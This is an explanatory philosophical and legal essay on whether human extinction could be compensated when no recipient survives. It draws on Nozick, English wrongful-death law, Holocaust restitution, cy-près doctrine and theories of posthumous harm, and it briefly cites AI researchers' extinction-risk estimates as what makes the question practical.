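# Can human extinction be compensated? The missing-recipient problem

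## What is compensation, and why does extinction pose a problem for it?

Compensation is something of value, usually money, that one party gives another to make up for a loss. If an explosion at a factory kills ten workers, the owner or the owner's insurer pays the workers' families, and a court can order the payment if necessary. If a catastrophe killed every human being, no families or other survivors would be left to receive compensation. This is the missing-recipient problem. It concerns ethics, law and the economics of risk, though the Australian minister Andrew Leigh remarks in a text from the Australian Treasury (2026) that economists have said relatively little about extinction.

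### Full compensation

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that full compensation leaves the victim "no worse off than he otherwise would have been", a definition philosophers still argue over. More exactly, a payment compensates person X for person Y's act if the act and the payment together leave X no worse off than X would have been with neither. Nozick also puts this in terms of economists' indifference curves. An indifference curve joins all the situations that a person ranks as equally good, and the payment has to put X on at least as high a curve as X would have been on if Y had not acted and X had not been paid.

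Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* gives an example in which Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle. Suppose that the bicycle was worth $400 and that Anderson spent $20 on buses before Olsson paid him. Under the definition, Olsson owes $420, because that sum makes the course of events with the theft and the payment as good for Anderson as the course of events with neither. Since the definition compares these two courses of events, rather than Anderson's positions before and after the theft, $420 is too little if a buyer would have given him $500 for the bicycle the next day. If Anderson took $200 worth of taxis when the bus would have done, Nozick would charge Olsson only for the bus, because he measures the loss of a victim who reacts with reasonable prudence.

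Nozick says that he "shamelessly" ignores the general difficulty of working out how well off someone would have been. He also passes over some narrower puzzles, including one he leaves in a footnote, about whether the victim should be indifferent at the time of the act or when the payment arrives. The choice makes little difference for a bicycle, but it matters a great deal for a killing, because the victim is no longer there to be indifferent when the payment arrives.

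Hayenhjelm distinguishes two readings of Nozick's test. On the "no worse off" reading, compensation must restore the victim's wellbeing to what it would have been without the harm, which requires a victim whose life can still go better. On the "would not mind" reading, compensation succeeds if the victim does not prefer the world without the harm. People have preferences about their own deaths while they are alive, so this reading could allow compensation in advance. Hayenhjelm distrusts it, however, because inferring consent from someone's preferences takes away that person's right to decide.

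### What else a payment can do

When Olsson stole Anderson's bicycle, he caused Anderson a loss and violated his right to the bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, as it would if the old one had been lost by accident, but it does nothing about the violation. Hayenhjelm therefore distinguishes non-apologetic compensation, which only restores what the victim lost, from apologetic compensation, which expresses regret through the offer of money, goods or services. She argues that an apologetic payment can be enough to right a wrong, even when the harm can't be repaired. Without the apology, a payment can amount to no more than a fee. A bully who pays in full after every assault has accepted a price for assaulting people without acknowledging that he wronged them, and he may well continue.

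Payments can also discourage the next wrongdoer, and Nozick sets out the arithmetic. A thief faces a probability *p* that the authorities catch him and a probability 1 − *p* that he keeps his gain, *G*. If they catch him, he hands back what is left of the gain, pays further compensation *C*, suffers the distress *D* of arrest and trial, and covers the cost *E* of finding and trying him. Prospects for deterrence are poor if

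*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose the police catch one bicycle thief in ten and the bicycle is worth $400 to the thief. The thief has a 90% chance of keeping it, so the expected gain is $360. Since the chance of getting caught is only 10%, the costs of getting caught would have to exceed $3,600 to outweigh that gain. Compensation for a bicycle is far less than that, which is why Nozick thinks a legal system may need penalties on top of compensation.

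Extinction affects these functions differently. A loss can be made up only to someone who has suffered it, and an apology needs someone to hear it. Deterrence doesn't need a recipient, because a fine would deter just as well if the court burned the money. But it does need a real prospect of having to pay, and after extinction *p* is zero. A payment meant to deter people from causing extinction therefore has to fall due before the catastrophe.

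### Extinction and catastrophes with survivors

Extinction here means the death of all living humans with no successors. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that writers use the word in several ways. The differences can change the moral verdict. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns sets out and then criticises the simplest definition, the biological one, which says that humanity is extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies.

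The words "with no successors" address a worry that Greaves (2023) raises about that version in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humans might evolve into a different species or be replaced by intelligent, sentient machines, and neither event need be a disaster from an impartial point of view. The clause also matters for compensation because successors could at least receive a payment, though it is doubtful that a gift to a civilisation of machines would make up for anything that happened to the people before it.

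"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than "extinction". Greaves uses it for events about as bad as premature extinction, including several that leave people alive: a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently reduces a small remnant to subsistence, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a change in climate that drastically cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Finneron-Burns describes an even more extreme case, in which one man and one woman survive and can feed themselves and have children, but can never rebuild the population. She doubts that their survival would comfort anyone who worries about existential risk, and she is surely right.

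The couple's survival is decisive for compensation, though, because they can still receive something, however little good it does them after losing nearly everything. As the death toll rises from ten towards the whole of humanity, fewer relatives and neighbours of the dead remain, but somebody is left until the last deaths. Torres holds that catastrophes which cause extinction differ from others in kind as well as degree. People may dispute that as a claim about how bad extinction is, but it is plainly true of who is left to be compensated.

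### Who could have a claim

The people who die have the most obvious claim to compensation, and there would be more than eight billion of them if the catastrophe happened today. Each would be the victim of a killing in the ordinary sense and would have the same complaint as a worker in the factory.

Past people are less obvious candidates. By Leigh's figure, roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far, and some of them gave up a great deal for later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that extinction would wrong these people by making their sacrifices less morally worthwhile. On this view, extinction would be wrong even if every living person agreed to it. Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that the argument is ambiguous about what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice.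 She also thinks it relies on an undefended assumption about "existential benefits", the good that people supposedly receive by coming into existence.

That assumption is central to the dispute over the next group, the people who would have been born. Leigh mentions trillions of them, and cites one estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. But if extinction happens, these people never exist. Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick follow T. M. Scanlon in denying that anyone can have an interest in being brought into existence, and conclude that extinction must be wrong for some other reason. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) disagree in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Either way, Nozick's test is hard to apply to this group, because it compares how well off a person is with how well off he would have been, and someone who never exists has no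 level of wellbeing to compare.

Part of the loss may also belong to nobody. Frick thinks that humanity has what he calls final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to anyone. If so, extinction would destroy something valuable without that part of the loss being a loss to any person. We might similarly regret the destruction of a great monument on a planet that no one would ever visit. This part of the loss cannot be compensated, because there was never anyone to compensate for it.

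### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the missing-recipient argument runs as follows.

1. A payment compensates for a harm only if someone receives it on account of that harm.
2. The recipient must be the person harmed or a substitute recipient, such as an heir, a community or a charity.
3. Compensation comes after the harm.
4. No one can receive anything at a time when he or she does not exist.
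5. After extinction, neither the people harmed nor any substitute recipient exists.
6. Therefore no payment can compensate for extinction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Defenders of posthumous compensation, which aims to make up for a wrong after the wronged person has died, reject premise 4. They hold that people can gain or lose after death, for instance when others carry out or ignore their wishes. Supporters of ex ante compensation, a payment to everyone at risk before anybody knows the outcome, dispute premise 3. Arguments about earlier and later generations challenge premise 2 by widening the group of people who might be owed compensation.

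Premise 5 comes close to being true by definition. Animals might outlive humanity, and a developer could in theory set up a fund for gorillas. But a gorilla does not receive compensation on behalf of a dead shopkeeper unless the shopkeeper wanted gorillas to have the money, and that case falls under the reply about wishes. Premise 1 is hard to deny as long as compensation means making up a loss. A payment that reaches nobody may still deter people, but deterrence does not make up anyone's loss.

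Showing that a payment can reach the victims of extinction, in advance or after death, does not show that it would be large enough to leave them no worse off. A harm is non-compensable if its victim cannot be fully compensated. Nozick noticed that a rule permitting people to cross others' boundaries as long as they compensate them amounts to a prohibition where no one could pay the compensation.

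Extinction would also remove the payer, because it would kill the owners of the company responsible, its insurers, and the judges who might have held it liable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, points out that no legal system would survive to enforce a developer's liability beyond the collateral it had already posted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that literally existential risks are commercially uninsurable. A missing payer is an easier problem to solve than a missing recipient, since a company can hand over money while it still exists. If the factory owner goes bankrupt, a government fund can pay the families instead, but if the families are dead, there is no one for the fund to pay.

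### Why AI makes the question practical

Some of the people who build AI now say publicly that it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The figure is one researcher's judgement, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) warns that such claims are impossible to validate. It also concerns future systems; *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers current risks low. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI, wrote that if people permanently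 lose control of superintelligence "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The survivors of such a catastrophe would have claims, and perhaps a court to hear them, but extinction would leave no claimant. The usual way of handling a dangerous industry, which is to let it operate and make it pay for the damage, would therefore fail because no one would be left to compensate.

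## Who is paid when the victim of a killing is dead?

Every killing leaves one recipient missing, because the person who lost most is dead. Over the past two centuries, courts and legislatures have directed payment to others, usually the victim's family but in harder cases a charity or a community. These substitute recipients are paid for quite different reasons, so it matters whose loss each payment compensates.

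### From no claim to two claims

In the English case *Baker v Bolton and others* (1808), Baker and his wife had fallen from the roof of a coach. She died, and he sought damages for the loss of her "comfort, fellowship, and assistance". Lord Ellenborough let the jury compensate Baker for his own bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's company up to the moment she died. He said that in a civil court "the death of a human being could not be complained of ...".

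Baker was suing for his own loss. The common law, which judges make case by case, also blocked his wife's claim, because a right to sue for a personal wrong died with the person who held it. According to Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland Bar, death defeated both the estate's action and the third party's. A wrongdoer therefore paid less for killing someone than for maiming them. A coach owner whose carelessness disabled a passenger for thirty years could owe damages for all thirty, but if the passenger died immediately, the owner owed the family nothing.

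The UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, better known as Lord Campbell's Act, changed the law so that close relatives could be compensated for a killing. If the victim could have sued had he or she lived, the wrongdoer was liable despite the death, and the damages went to the victim's wife, husband, parents and children. An Act of 1934 also let the victim's own claim pass to the estate, so a killing in England can now lead to two separate claims.

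Suppose one of the workers in the factory explosion dies three weeks later. She earned £40,000 a year and spent £25,000 of it on her husband and children. Her estate can claim for what she lost before she died, which the Law Commission's *Claims for Wrongful Death* (1999) lists as pain, suffering, loss of amenity, earnings up to the death, and medical and nursing costs. This is her own claim, continued by her representatives, and it would pass to the estate even if she had died of something unrelated to the explosion. Her husband and children can claim under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976 for their own loss of her support, with the calculation starting from about £25,000 a year. Clyde & Co's *Fatal Accidents Act dependency claims* (2026) explains that these damages must be in proportion to the injury the death causes the dependants.

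Nobody can claim for the decades she would have lived. The sum excludes the £15,000 a year she would have spent on herself and everything she would have enjoyed for free. If the explosion had killed her at once, her estate would have had almost nothing to claim.

The law also gives a few close relatives a fixed sum for bereavement, which was £7,500 when the Law Commission reported. It is £15,120 for deaths since May 2020, according to *BBK Manifesto 2025* (2025), a call for reform by the law firm Bolt Burdon Kemp. This sum compensates the relatives for their grief, so it too is for the living. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah attacked a rule that lets a widow collect full damages even when she has remarried and suffered no financial loss. His complaint makes sense only if the damages are for her loss, because her remarriage does not reduce her dead husband's loss.

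The estate's claim and the dependants' claim both require survivors, because someone must inherit the estate and a dependant must be alive to need support. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* includes even cousins and their children among possible dependants, but a cousin who never relied on the victim has no support to lose.

### Property without heirs

The Nazis murdered many entire families, leaving nobody to inherit their property. Property without an heir normally passes to the state, a rule called escheat. In Germany after 1945, escheat would have given the German states the property of people whom the German government had robbed and murdered.

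Takei's *The Creation of the Jewish Restitution Successor Organization (JRSO)* describes how the American occupation authorities avoided escheat, in which heirless property passes to the state. Most of the unclaimed property was likely to be Jewish, because the Nazis' other political and religious victims usually had surviving relatives. Military Government Law No. 59, issued in November 1947, therefore let a successor organisation take the place of the missing heirs. The law presumed that victims whose whereabouts had been unknown since the end of the war had died on 8 May 1945. The successor organisation could claim any property that nobody else had claimed within six months of the law taking effect.

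The Allies could not agree on who the successor should be. The Soviet Union opposed any organisation for a single ethnic group and saw no reason to stop the state from inheriting. The French wanted one body for everyone the Nazis had persecuted, with Jews getting 95% of the seats and of the proceeds, because they thought separate treatment for Jews would continue Nazi racial theory. The British feared the money would reach the anti-British movement in Palestine, and moved towards the French position. Small Jewish communities had also re-formed in Germany and claimed to be the successors themselves, but American Jewish leaders hardly regarded them as rightful heirs to the large and wealthy communities that had existed before Hitler. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, eventually gave up on reaching agreement and acted for the American zone alone. A community of victims has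 no obvious representative, so some authority has to choose one.

*Restitution of Victims' Assets*, a staff report for a US presidential commission, records that the successor organisation used what it recovered to help survivors around the world. But it recovered only the victims' property, and returning a stolen house does not make up for the murder of its owner. The Allies made a similar distinction in their Paris reparations agreement, which set aside up to $25 million from German assets in neutral countries, together with gold and other valuables, for refugees who could not go home. The money was for resettlement and rehabilitation, and the agreement ruled out using it to compensate individuals.

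A successor's position is also awkward when a real heir turns up late. The Claims Conference negotiates with Germany on behalf of Jewish victims. According to The Jerusalem Post's *In Holocaust restitution, a debate over aiding survivors or compensating heirs*, the Conference became the legal successor where heirs had missed the deadline for claims. Lawyers have accused it of giving away private property.

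### The next best recipient

American courts face a milder version of the same difficulty in class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Some members of the group never claim their money, and others would get too little to justify mailing a payment. Courts can then apply cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", and give the leftover money to a purpose close to that of the lawsuit. Judges first used the doctrine when a charitable gift in a will would otherwise have failed, redirecting it to a recipient close to what the dead person had intended.

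Congressional Research Service's *Is Cy Pres A-OK?* (2018) describes a settlement in which Google, accused of disclosing its users' search terms, agreed to pay $5.3 million to six organisations that promote internet privacy. The class had about 129 million members, so an equal split would have given each member 4 cents. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that such payments, known as cy-près, are "not a form of relief to the absent class members". HLLI's *SCOTUS Punts in Cy Pres Case* (2019), a statement from the objectors' side, quotes him with approval. The other justices sent the case back on a different point without deciding whether such settlements are lawful. Judges still disagree about them. Daily Journal's *Dissent warns Google privacy settlement stretches cy pres too far* (2026) reports on an appeal in which more than $42 million of a $62 million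 settlement went to nonprofits over a judge's objection.

Courts have been reluctant to send dead claimants' money to a good cause. *California Federal Court Rejects Cy Pres Distribution In Massive Class Action* (Maatman, Anderson and Perry, 2025) describes a dispute over more than $63 million for the claims of dead Vietnam veterans injured by the herbicide Agent Orange. The veterans' lawyers proposed giving the money to a good cause, which is called a cy-près distribution. Judge William Alsup found that neither the settlement nor any statute authorized this, and told the lawyers to look harder for survivors or pay the veterans' estates.

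*In re Holocaust Victim Assets Litigation* (2005), a US Second Circuit appeal over a $1.25 billion settlement with Swiss banks, is closer to the missing-recipient problem. The Nazis had killed thousands of gay men. West Germany went on prosecuting gay men under the same laws until 1969, and many of the victims probably left no heirs. Searches found fewer than a dozen survivors, seven of them in need. The Pink Triangle Coalition, a group of gay and lesbian organisations, asked the court to put 1% of the settlement, or $12.5 million, towards helping needy survivors, research, education and preventing similar persecution. The court refused, holding that victims were entitled to money as individuals and not as a group. It gave priority to destitute survivors, of whom there were 135,000 in the former Soviet Union alone. Most of these survivors were Jewish, so the judges preferred living people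 whom the Nazis had persecuted for a different reason to projects in memory of the dead. A court could not apply that preference if there were no survivors.

### What a killer owes when there is nobody to pay

In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu asks what a killer owes a victim who can no longer be compensated. If Jones wrongfully breaks Smith's finger, he has to pay Smith's medical bills and make up for the pain and lost wages. If Jones kills Smith instead, he can't compensate him. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, Jones seems to owe Smith nothing, even though killing him is far worse than breaking his finger.

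Jones may well owe money to Smith's family, but Karhu argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Jones owes them for the harm he did to them, and whether there is any depends on facts about Smith's life that have little to do with how bad it is to kill him. Smith may have had no family, or Jones may have killed them too. The philosopher Saul Smilansky concluded from cases like this that morality contains a paradox. Karhu thinks the paradox disappears if a wrongdoer can have obligations to someone other than the victim. On his view, a person who wrongfully harms another acquires a duty to promote the impartial good, meaning whatever makes the world better overall, in proportion to the part of the harm that can't be compensated.

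His reason is that a wrongful killing is bad for the victim and also makes the world worse. The killer therefore has one duty to the victim and another to restore the value that the killing removed from the world. Full compensation fulfils both duties, because making up the victim's loss also makes up the world's. Suppose that Wright's assault leaves Edwards paralysed and reduces his wellbeing by 100 units, and that no treatment or payment could restore more than 30. Wright owes Edwards the 30 and has to do 70 units' worth of good elsewhere. The two duties also explain why Olsson can't keep Anderson's bicycle and send $420 to a charity instead, since he would still have a duty to Anderson.

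Karhu considers whether the killer's duty might be to suffer or to repent. He rejects suffering because a killer might spend years doing hard volunteer work and come to enjoy it, and nobody would say he had failed in his duty. Repentance fails because killers who can't feel remorse would owe nothing. A more troubling objection is that a rich murderer could fulfill his duty with a donation, since by some estimates it costs only several thousand pounds to save a life in the poorest countries. Karhu answers that the price is low because the world is already unfair, and that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich. This explains why the murderer gets off lightly, but it gives us little reason to be comfortable with that.

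Karhu's duty is much easier to satisfy than an English damages claim, because it needs no widow, heir or community, only a wrongdoer who can act and a world that he can improve. Extinction removes the wrongdoer, though the world remains. If Jones kills everyone, including himself, he owes nothing to anyone, on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Karhu set out to avoid this result, and his solution does so for every killing except human extinction.

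### Are descendants the people to pay?

Wheeler (1997), in *Reparations Reconstructed*, thinks it is a mistake to treat descendants as creditors, though they are the obvious substitutes when the victims of an old injustice have died. He accepts that people can be entitled to reparations for an injustice only if they would have existed without it, and he tests this idea on his own family. His grandfather unjustly lost a large farm in Virginia at the start of the Great Depression. The family moved to Ohio, where Wheeler's mother met his father during a summer job. If his grandfather had kept the farm, he would probably have had richer grandchildren, but Wheeler would not have existed.

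Even a slight change in what two people do in the hours before a conception would lead to a different child, so almost any injustice before a person's conception was necessary for that person to exist. Nozick's test then can't be applied, because there is no other course of events in which the descendant is better off. The argument doesn't apply to children who are alive when their parent dies. A four-year-old whose mother dies in the factory explosion would have existed without it and would have had a mother.

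A family, tribe or nation can outlive its members, so perhaps the community is the victim. Wheeler objects that everyone belongs to too many communities. He counts both the Picts and the Celts who took their land among his ancestors, so he would owe reparations to himself. Some writers recognise only communities that see themselves as communities. But then a campaigner could create a debt by reviving Pictish identity, and an oppressor could cancel one by suppressing it. Wheeler compares the oppressor to a robber who reduces his debt by killing his victim. Karhu was troubled by much the same way of escaping a debt.

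Wheeler thinks people can have reason to favour the descendants of those whom their ancestors wronged. If the dead can benefit at all, they benefit when their children do well, because nearly every parent wants that. The benefit fades with distance. If half of each person's welfare depends on how their children fare, a quarter depends on their grandchildren and an eighth on their great-grandchildren. He thinks this permits people to help the descendants but gives the descendants no right to demand it.

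His argument matters for catastrophes that stop just short of extinction. If a few hundred people survived and rebuilt the population, the survivors would have claims, but their great-grandchildren would not, because they would owe their existence to the catastrophe.

### Substitutes at each scale

The following table lists who could receive payment when one person, a whole family, a whole people or all of humanity dies, assuming someone is left to pay.

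| Who dies | Relatives with losses of their own | Someone to take over the victim's claim or property | A community or successor organisation | A charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Spouse, children, parents and other dependants | Heirs, through the estate | Seldom needed | Yes |
| A whole family | Perhaps a cousin who relied on them | A distant heir, or else the state | Friends, neighbours, a congregation | Yes |
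| A whole people | Relatives by marriage outside the group, if any | The state, or a successor that the law appoints | Only a related group elsewhere | Yes |
| All of humanity | None | None | None | None |

The Holocaust falls between the second and third rows. The Nazis destroyed families and whole towns, but large Jewish populations survived elsewhere, and their organisations could claim the property and knew whom to help with it. If no Jews had survived anywhere, a court could still have given the money to other victims of the Nazis or to a charity, but those recipients would have had a much weaker connection to the original owners. As the death toll rises, the available recipients are less closely connected to the dead.

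### Did substitutes ever compensate the victim?

A sceptic could say that nothing of value disappears in the last row. Smith's widow receives money for her own loss, and a charity receives it because a judge has to send it somewhere. Smith himself gets nothing in either case. On this view, extinction removes only a convention about where to send the money.

The sceptic is right about the loss of life itself. English law gives no one damages for the years that the factory worker would have lived, and Justice Thomas and Karhu each deny that paying someone else relieves the person who suffered the harm. This strengthens the missing-recipient argument, because its second premise can now be stated without mentioning substitutes, and no payment after a death can compensate the person who died. It also makes extinction less unusual, because the death of a hermit without friends or family would raise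 the same difficulty. Extinction would raise it for everyone alive at the time.

But the estate's claim is more than a convention. The worker was in pain and without wages for three weeks, and the factory owner owed her for both while she was alive. Paying her heirs treats that debt as part of her property, like a loan she had made. If her death cancelled it, the owner would profit from having killed her. Extinction would cancel every debt of this kind, including debts for injuries unrelated to the catastrophe.

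The dependants' losses are real too, but they arise only if the dependants survive. If the explosion kills the worker, her son loses her support for years and can claim for it. If it kills him too, he never goes without her support, so he has no claim. Damages for lost support therefore rise with the number of deaths only as long as there are dependants left to claim. If everyone died, these damages would fall to zero, although the harm would be greater than ever. Punitive damages, which courts award to punish, could not make up the difference afterwards, since they also need a claimant. Killing would again cost less than maiming, as it did before Parliament let relatives sue in 1846, because no relatives would be left to sue.

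## Can the dead themselves be compensated?

Karhu says, without argument, that Jones can't compensate Smith after killing him. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, quotes the remark as a sign of how obvious the point seems, but observes that two of the three main kinds of theory about what makes a life go well allow the opposite view. If one of those theories is right, something people do after Smith's death could still be good for Smith, and the missing-recipient argument would need more support than the fact that the victims are dead.

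### Death and the events that follow it

Suppose that a man called Zed wants to be cremated, but the undertaker buries him. Whether Zed's death is bad for him and whether the burial is bad for him are separate questions. On the leading account, a death is bad for the person who dies if he would have had a better life without it. Someone can accept that account and still think that the burial does Zed no harm. Posthumous compensation depends on the question about the burial, because anything done for Zed now would also come after his death. That question is puzzling only if there is no afterlife. If Zed were in heaven, what people did could still please or upset him.

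Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves. If so, Zed's death can harm him by depriving him of later pleasures, but the burial can't harm him and no gift or apology could benefit him. On a desire theory, getting what we want is good for us and not getting it is bad for us, even if we never find out. The burial is therefore bad for Zed, who wanted to be cremated.

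Objective-list theorists believe that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. This view can have strange results. In an example of Heathwood's, the actor Christopher Walken dies this year believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If false beliefs are bad for people, Walken's life will have been slightly worse if the Academy votes for someone else.

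Philosophers choose between theories of well-being partly by what they imply about the dead, so they can't simply find the true theory first and then apply it to the dead. Mark Overvold, a desire theorist, found it so hard to see how events after death could affect a person's self-interest that he restricted his theory to exclude them.

### The argument from unfelt harm

The main argument for posthumous harm begins with harms to the living.

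1. An event can be bad for someone without affecting that person's experience.
2. If so, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for that person.
3. Therefore, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for that person.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel supports the first premise with the example of a man whose friends betray him and laugh at him behind his back. He never finds out or suffers for it, yet he seems unfortunate. Nozick's experience machine also supports the premise. The machine would give you the experience of writing a great novel while you floated in a tank, but many people judge that they would be better off actually writing the novel, even if they couldn't tell the difference. Some philosophers reject the premise, but they have to say that the betrayed man has suffered no misfortune, which is hard to believe.

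The second premise is weaker. The betrayed man exists while his friends are laughing at him, but Zed doesn't exist when the undertaker buries him. Epicurus similarly argued that death has not come while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it has. The underlying principle is that something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists then. The words "in itself" are necessary. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house two years before Jules is born there, the dumping may well harm him, but only the later illness is bad in itself for him, and he exists when he is ill.

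Heathwood calls this the problem of the missing subject. It is the missing-recipient problem for one person, and he distinguishes four replies to it.

### When the benefit arrives, and to whom

The most popular reply is that Zed suffers the harm while he is still alive, because the burial makes it true that he spent his last years wanting something he would not get. Later events often make things true of earlier ones without changing the past. If Mia announces that the cigarette she is smoking is her last, then smokes another five years later, she makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last. In the same way, a publisher who brings out a dead writer's novel makes it true that the writer was working on a book that people would read.

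Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, defends this view with the case of Priam, the king of Troy. If Priam had died content while the Greek fleet was still at sea, we would hardly judge his life a greater success than if he had lived to see the city burn, because everything he had built was about to be destroyed anyway. But Scarre admits that another case points the other way. A painter called Vin Gough craves recognition, sells almost nothing and dies in a garret believing himself a failure. Galleries later pay millions for his pictures. It is hard to believe that this fame made his life in the garret any better. Scarre's explanation is that we think of Priam's ruined achievements but of Gough's daily misery. If Gough had cared little about the critics of his day and had painted for posterity, the later fame would have been good for him. And if Priam had cared only about his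 own comfort, he would have lost nothing when Troy fell after his death.

Other philosophers place the harm or benefit after death and look for something that still exists to receive it. Joel Feinberg proposed that a dead person's interests could be the subject of harm, but later gave this up because it treated interests "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling proposes an immaterial "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once proposed that we continue after death as abstract objects. It is unclear why a benefit to any of these would be a benefit to Zed. An abstract object is also a worse substitute recipient than a widow, because it cannot spend the money.

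A third group accepts that harms and benefits can occur after death with nobody there to have them. Frugé now prefers this view, and Harriet Baber also holds it. One difficulty is that it places the harm when the event happens rather than when the person has the desire. Suppose Fabienne has recently become a baseball fan and wishes the Los Angeles Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. On this view, the defeat was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

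The last reply is that the burial harms Zed at no time. This can't be true of harms in general, since a headache is bad for someone exactly while it lasts. It could be true only of certain harms that happen after death, and Heathwood reasonably finds that restriction ad hoc.

The first reply is the most plausible. Its defenders can accept the missing-recipient argument's claim that no one receives anything while they do not exist. They deny only that the payment and the benefit must come at the same time. A publisher can act after the writer's death, and the writer can have benefited while she was alive.

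### Old wishes and the size of the benefit

An example of Richard Brandt's raises a serious difficulty for this reply. His six-year-old son decides that he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. By the time he turns fifty, he no longer wants to, and it seems absurd to say that staying off the roller coaster harms him. The dead no longer want anything either, so perhaps we can ignore their wishes too.

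Defenders of posthumous harm answer that many wishes come with an unspoken condition. I want to go for a walk later only if I still feel like it then. The boy's wish to ride the roller coaster at fifty has the same condition, so it lapses when he stops wanting to. Zed's wish to be cremated survives his death because nobody wants a cremation on the condition that he still wants one when the time comes. This helps, but the boy might have insisted at six that he should ride at fifty whether he wanted to or not, and acting on that wish would still seem absurd.

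Another answer is that leaving the wish unfulfilled did harm the boy, but we can ignore the harm because it is in the past. People do care less about past pain than about future pain. But if this explanation is right, the undertaker can ignore Zed's harm too, since it is also in the past. A benefit nobody has any reason to provide would be a poor basis for compensation. Heathwood thinks defenders of posthumous harm may be able to escape this problem, since it isn't clear that we should discount other people's past harms, or discount past disappointments the way we discount past pains. He ends without deciding whether posthumous harm is real.

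Even if the dead can be benefited, the benefit has to be large enough to pass Nozick's test. Suppose the worker killed in the factory explosion left an unpublished novel and would otherwise have lived forty more years. If the owner pays a publisher to bring the novel out, this compensates her fully only if publication was worth more to her than those forty years. It does not compensate her at all if she would have found a publisher herself.

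A few people might pass the test. Scarre discusses a woman who lives almost entirely for the preservation of Venice. If she would gladly have died to save the city, killing her and saving Venice might leave her no worse off. For nearly everyone else, fulfilling a wish after their death could make up for only a small part of what they lose by being killed.

### Repairing an injustice without benefiting the dead

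It may be possible to do something for the dead without improving their well-being. In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska imagines that she has written a novel and that someone has stolen the manuscript from her publisher without her knowledge. Returning the manuscript would remove a barrier to her becoming a published novelist, whether or not she had died in the meantime. Some opportunities arise only after death, such as the opportunity to bury Chopin's heart in Warsaw.

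She argues that a just society has to give people a fair chance of getting what they care about, because it would be disrespectful to decide for them what matters. People care a great deal about what will happen after they die, and they organise their lives around it. Following Feinberg, she uses the term "surviving preferences" for things a person wanted in life that others can still fulfil or frustrate after the person's death. She thinks we can benefit the dead, but her argument doesn't rely on it.

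She sets four conditions. First, fulfilling the wish must be compatible with the rest of justice, so nobody owes anything to a racist project, and her daughters need not talk to her every week just because she would like them to. Second, the wish must belong to the person, which rules out stray urges and wishes produced by injustice. Third, it must not be too irrational, as a lifelong ambition to count blades of grass might be. Fourth, fulfilling the wish must not make a mockery of it. If she prides herself on judging the size of an audience and says there are 100 people in a seminar room when there are only 11, someone could make her right by bringing in another 89, but this would not make her a good judge of audiences.

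Some wishes are not about the person who has them. Stemplowska, for example, wants humanity to find out one day whether John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor burned Thomas Carlyle's only draft of his history of the French Revolution on purpose. Ronald Dworkin thought that a government need not try to satisfy people's visions of an ideal world equally. Stemplowska replies that people can care about such things as much as they care about themselves, so counting only their wishes about themselves would be arbitrary. Another objection is that we should ask people before acting on their behalf. If vandals damage a fence that you are painting, I should wake you before I repaint it, since you may want to do it yourself or may have lost interest. She answers that we ask the living because they can change their minds, which the dead cannot do.

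Stemplowska's argument supports partial repair and gives no reason to expect full compensation. Suppose someone murders an activist who was going to give money to a forest fund. On the narrower of two views Stemplowska considers, we have to address a particular loss that the murder caused, and a donation to the forest fund does that. On the more permissive view, fulfilling any of the activist's surviving preferences will help. Neither view implies that we can make up for the loss of the activist's life, which Stemplowska calls the most important loss. By mitigating an injustice, she means reducing it by any amount, and she thinks we can do far more of this for the living than for the dead.

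In *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, Meyer argues that we can have duties towards the dead even if nothing we do can affect them and they no longer have rights or interests. In his example, a dying man he calls Alfred Nobel asks his friend Barbara to make sure that his fortune pays for a science prize, and she promises. Nobel's right to have her keep the promise ends when he dies, but the reasons behind that right remain. He asked, she agreed, and everyone has an interest in being able to trust promises that they won't be alive to check. Barbara is therefore still bound, although keeping the promise does Nobel no good. Dorsey, in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, also denies that the well-being or interests of the dead are why their wishes matter.

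Meyer thinks we owe victims of historical injustice the reputation they deserve, even if they never asked anyone for anything. That includes public recognition that others wronged them. A memorial or an official day of remembrance can provide this recognition, which he calls symbolic compensation. By building a memorial, people express that they would really compensate the victims if they could, and the gesture takes on some of the value of real compensation.

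### Which wishes need living people?

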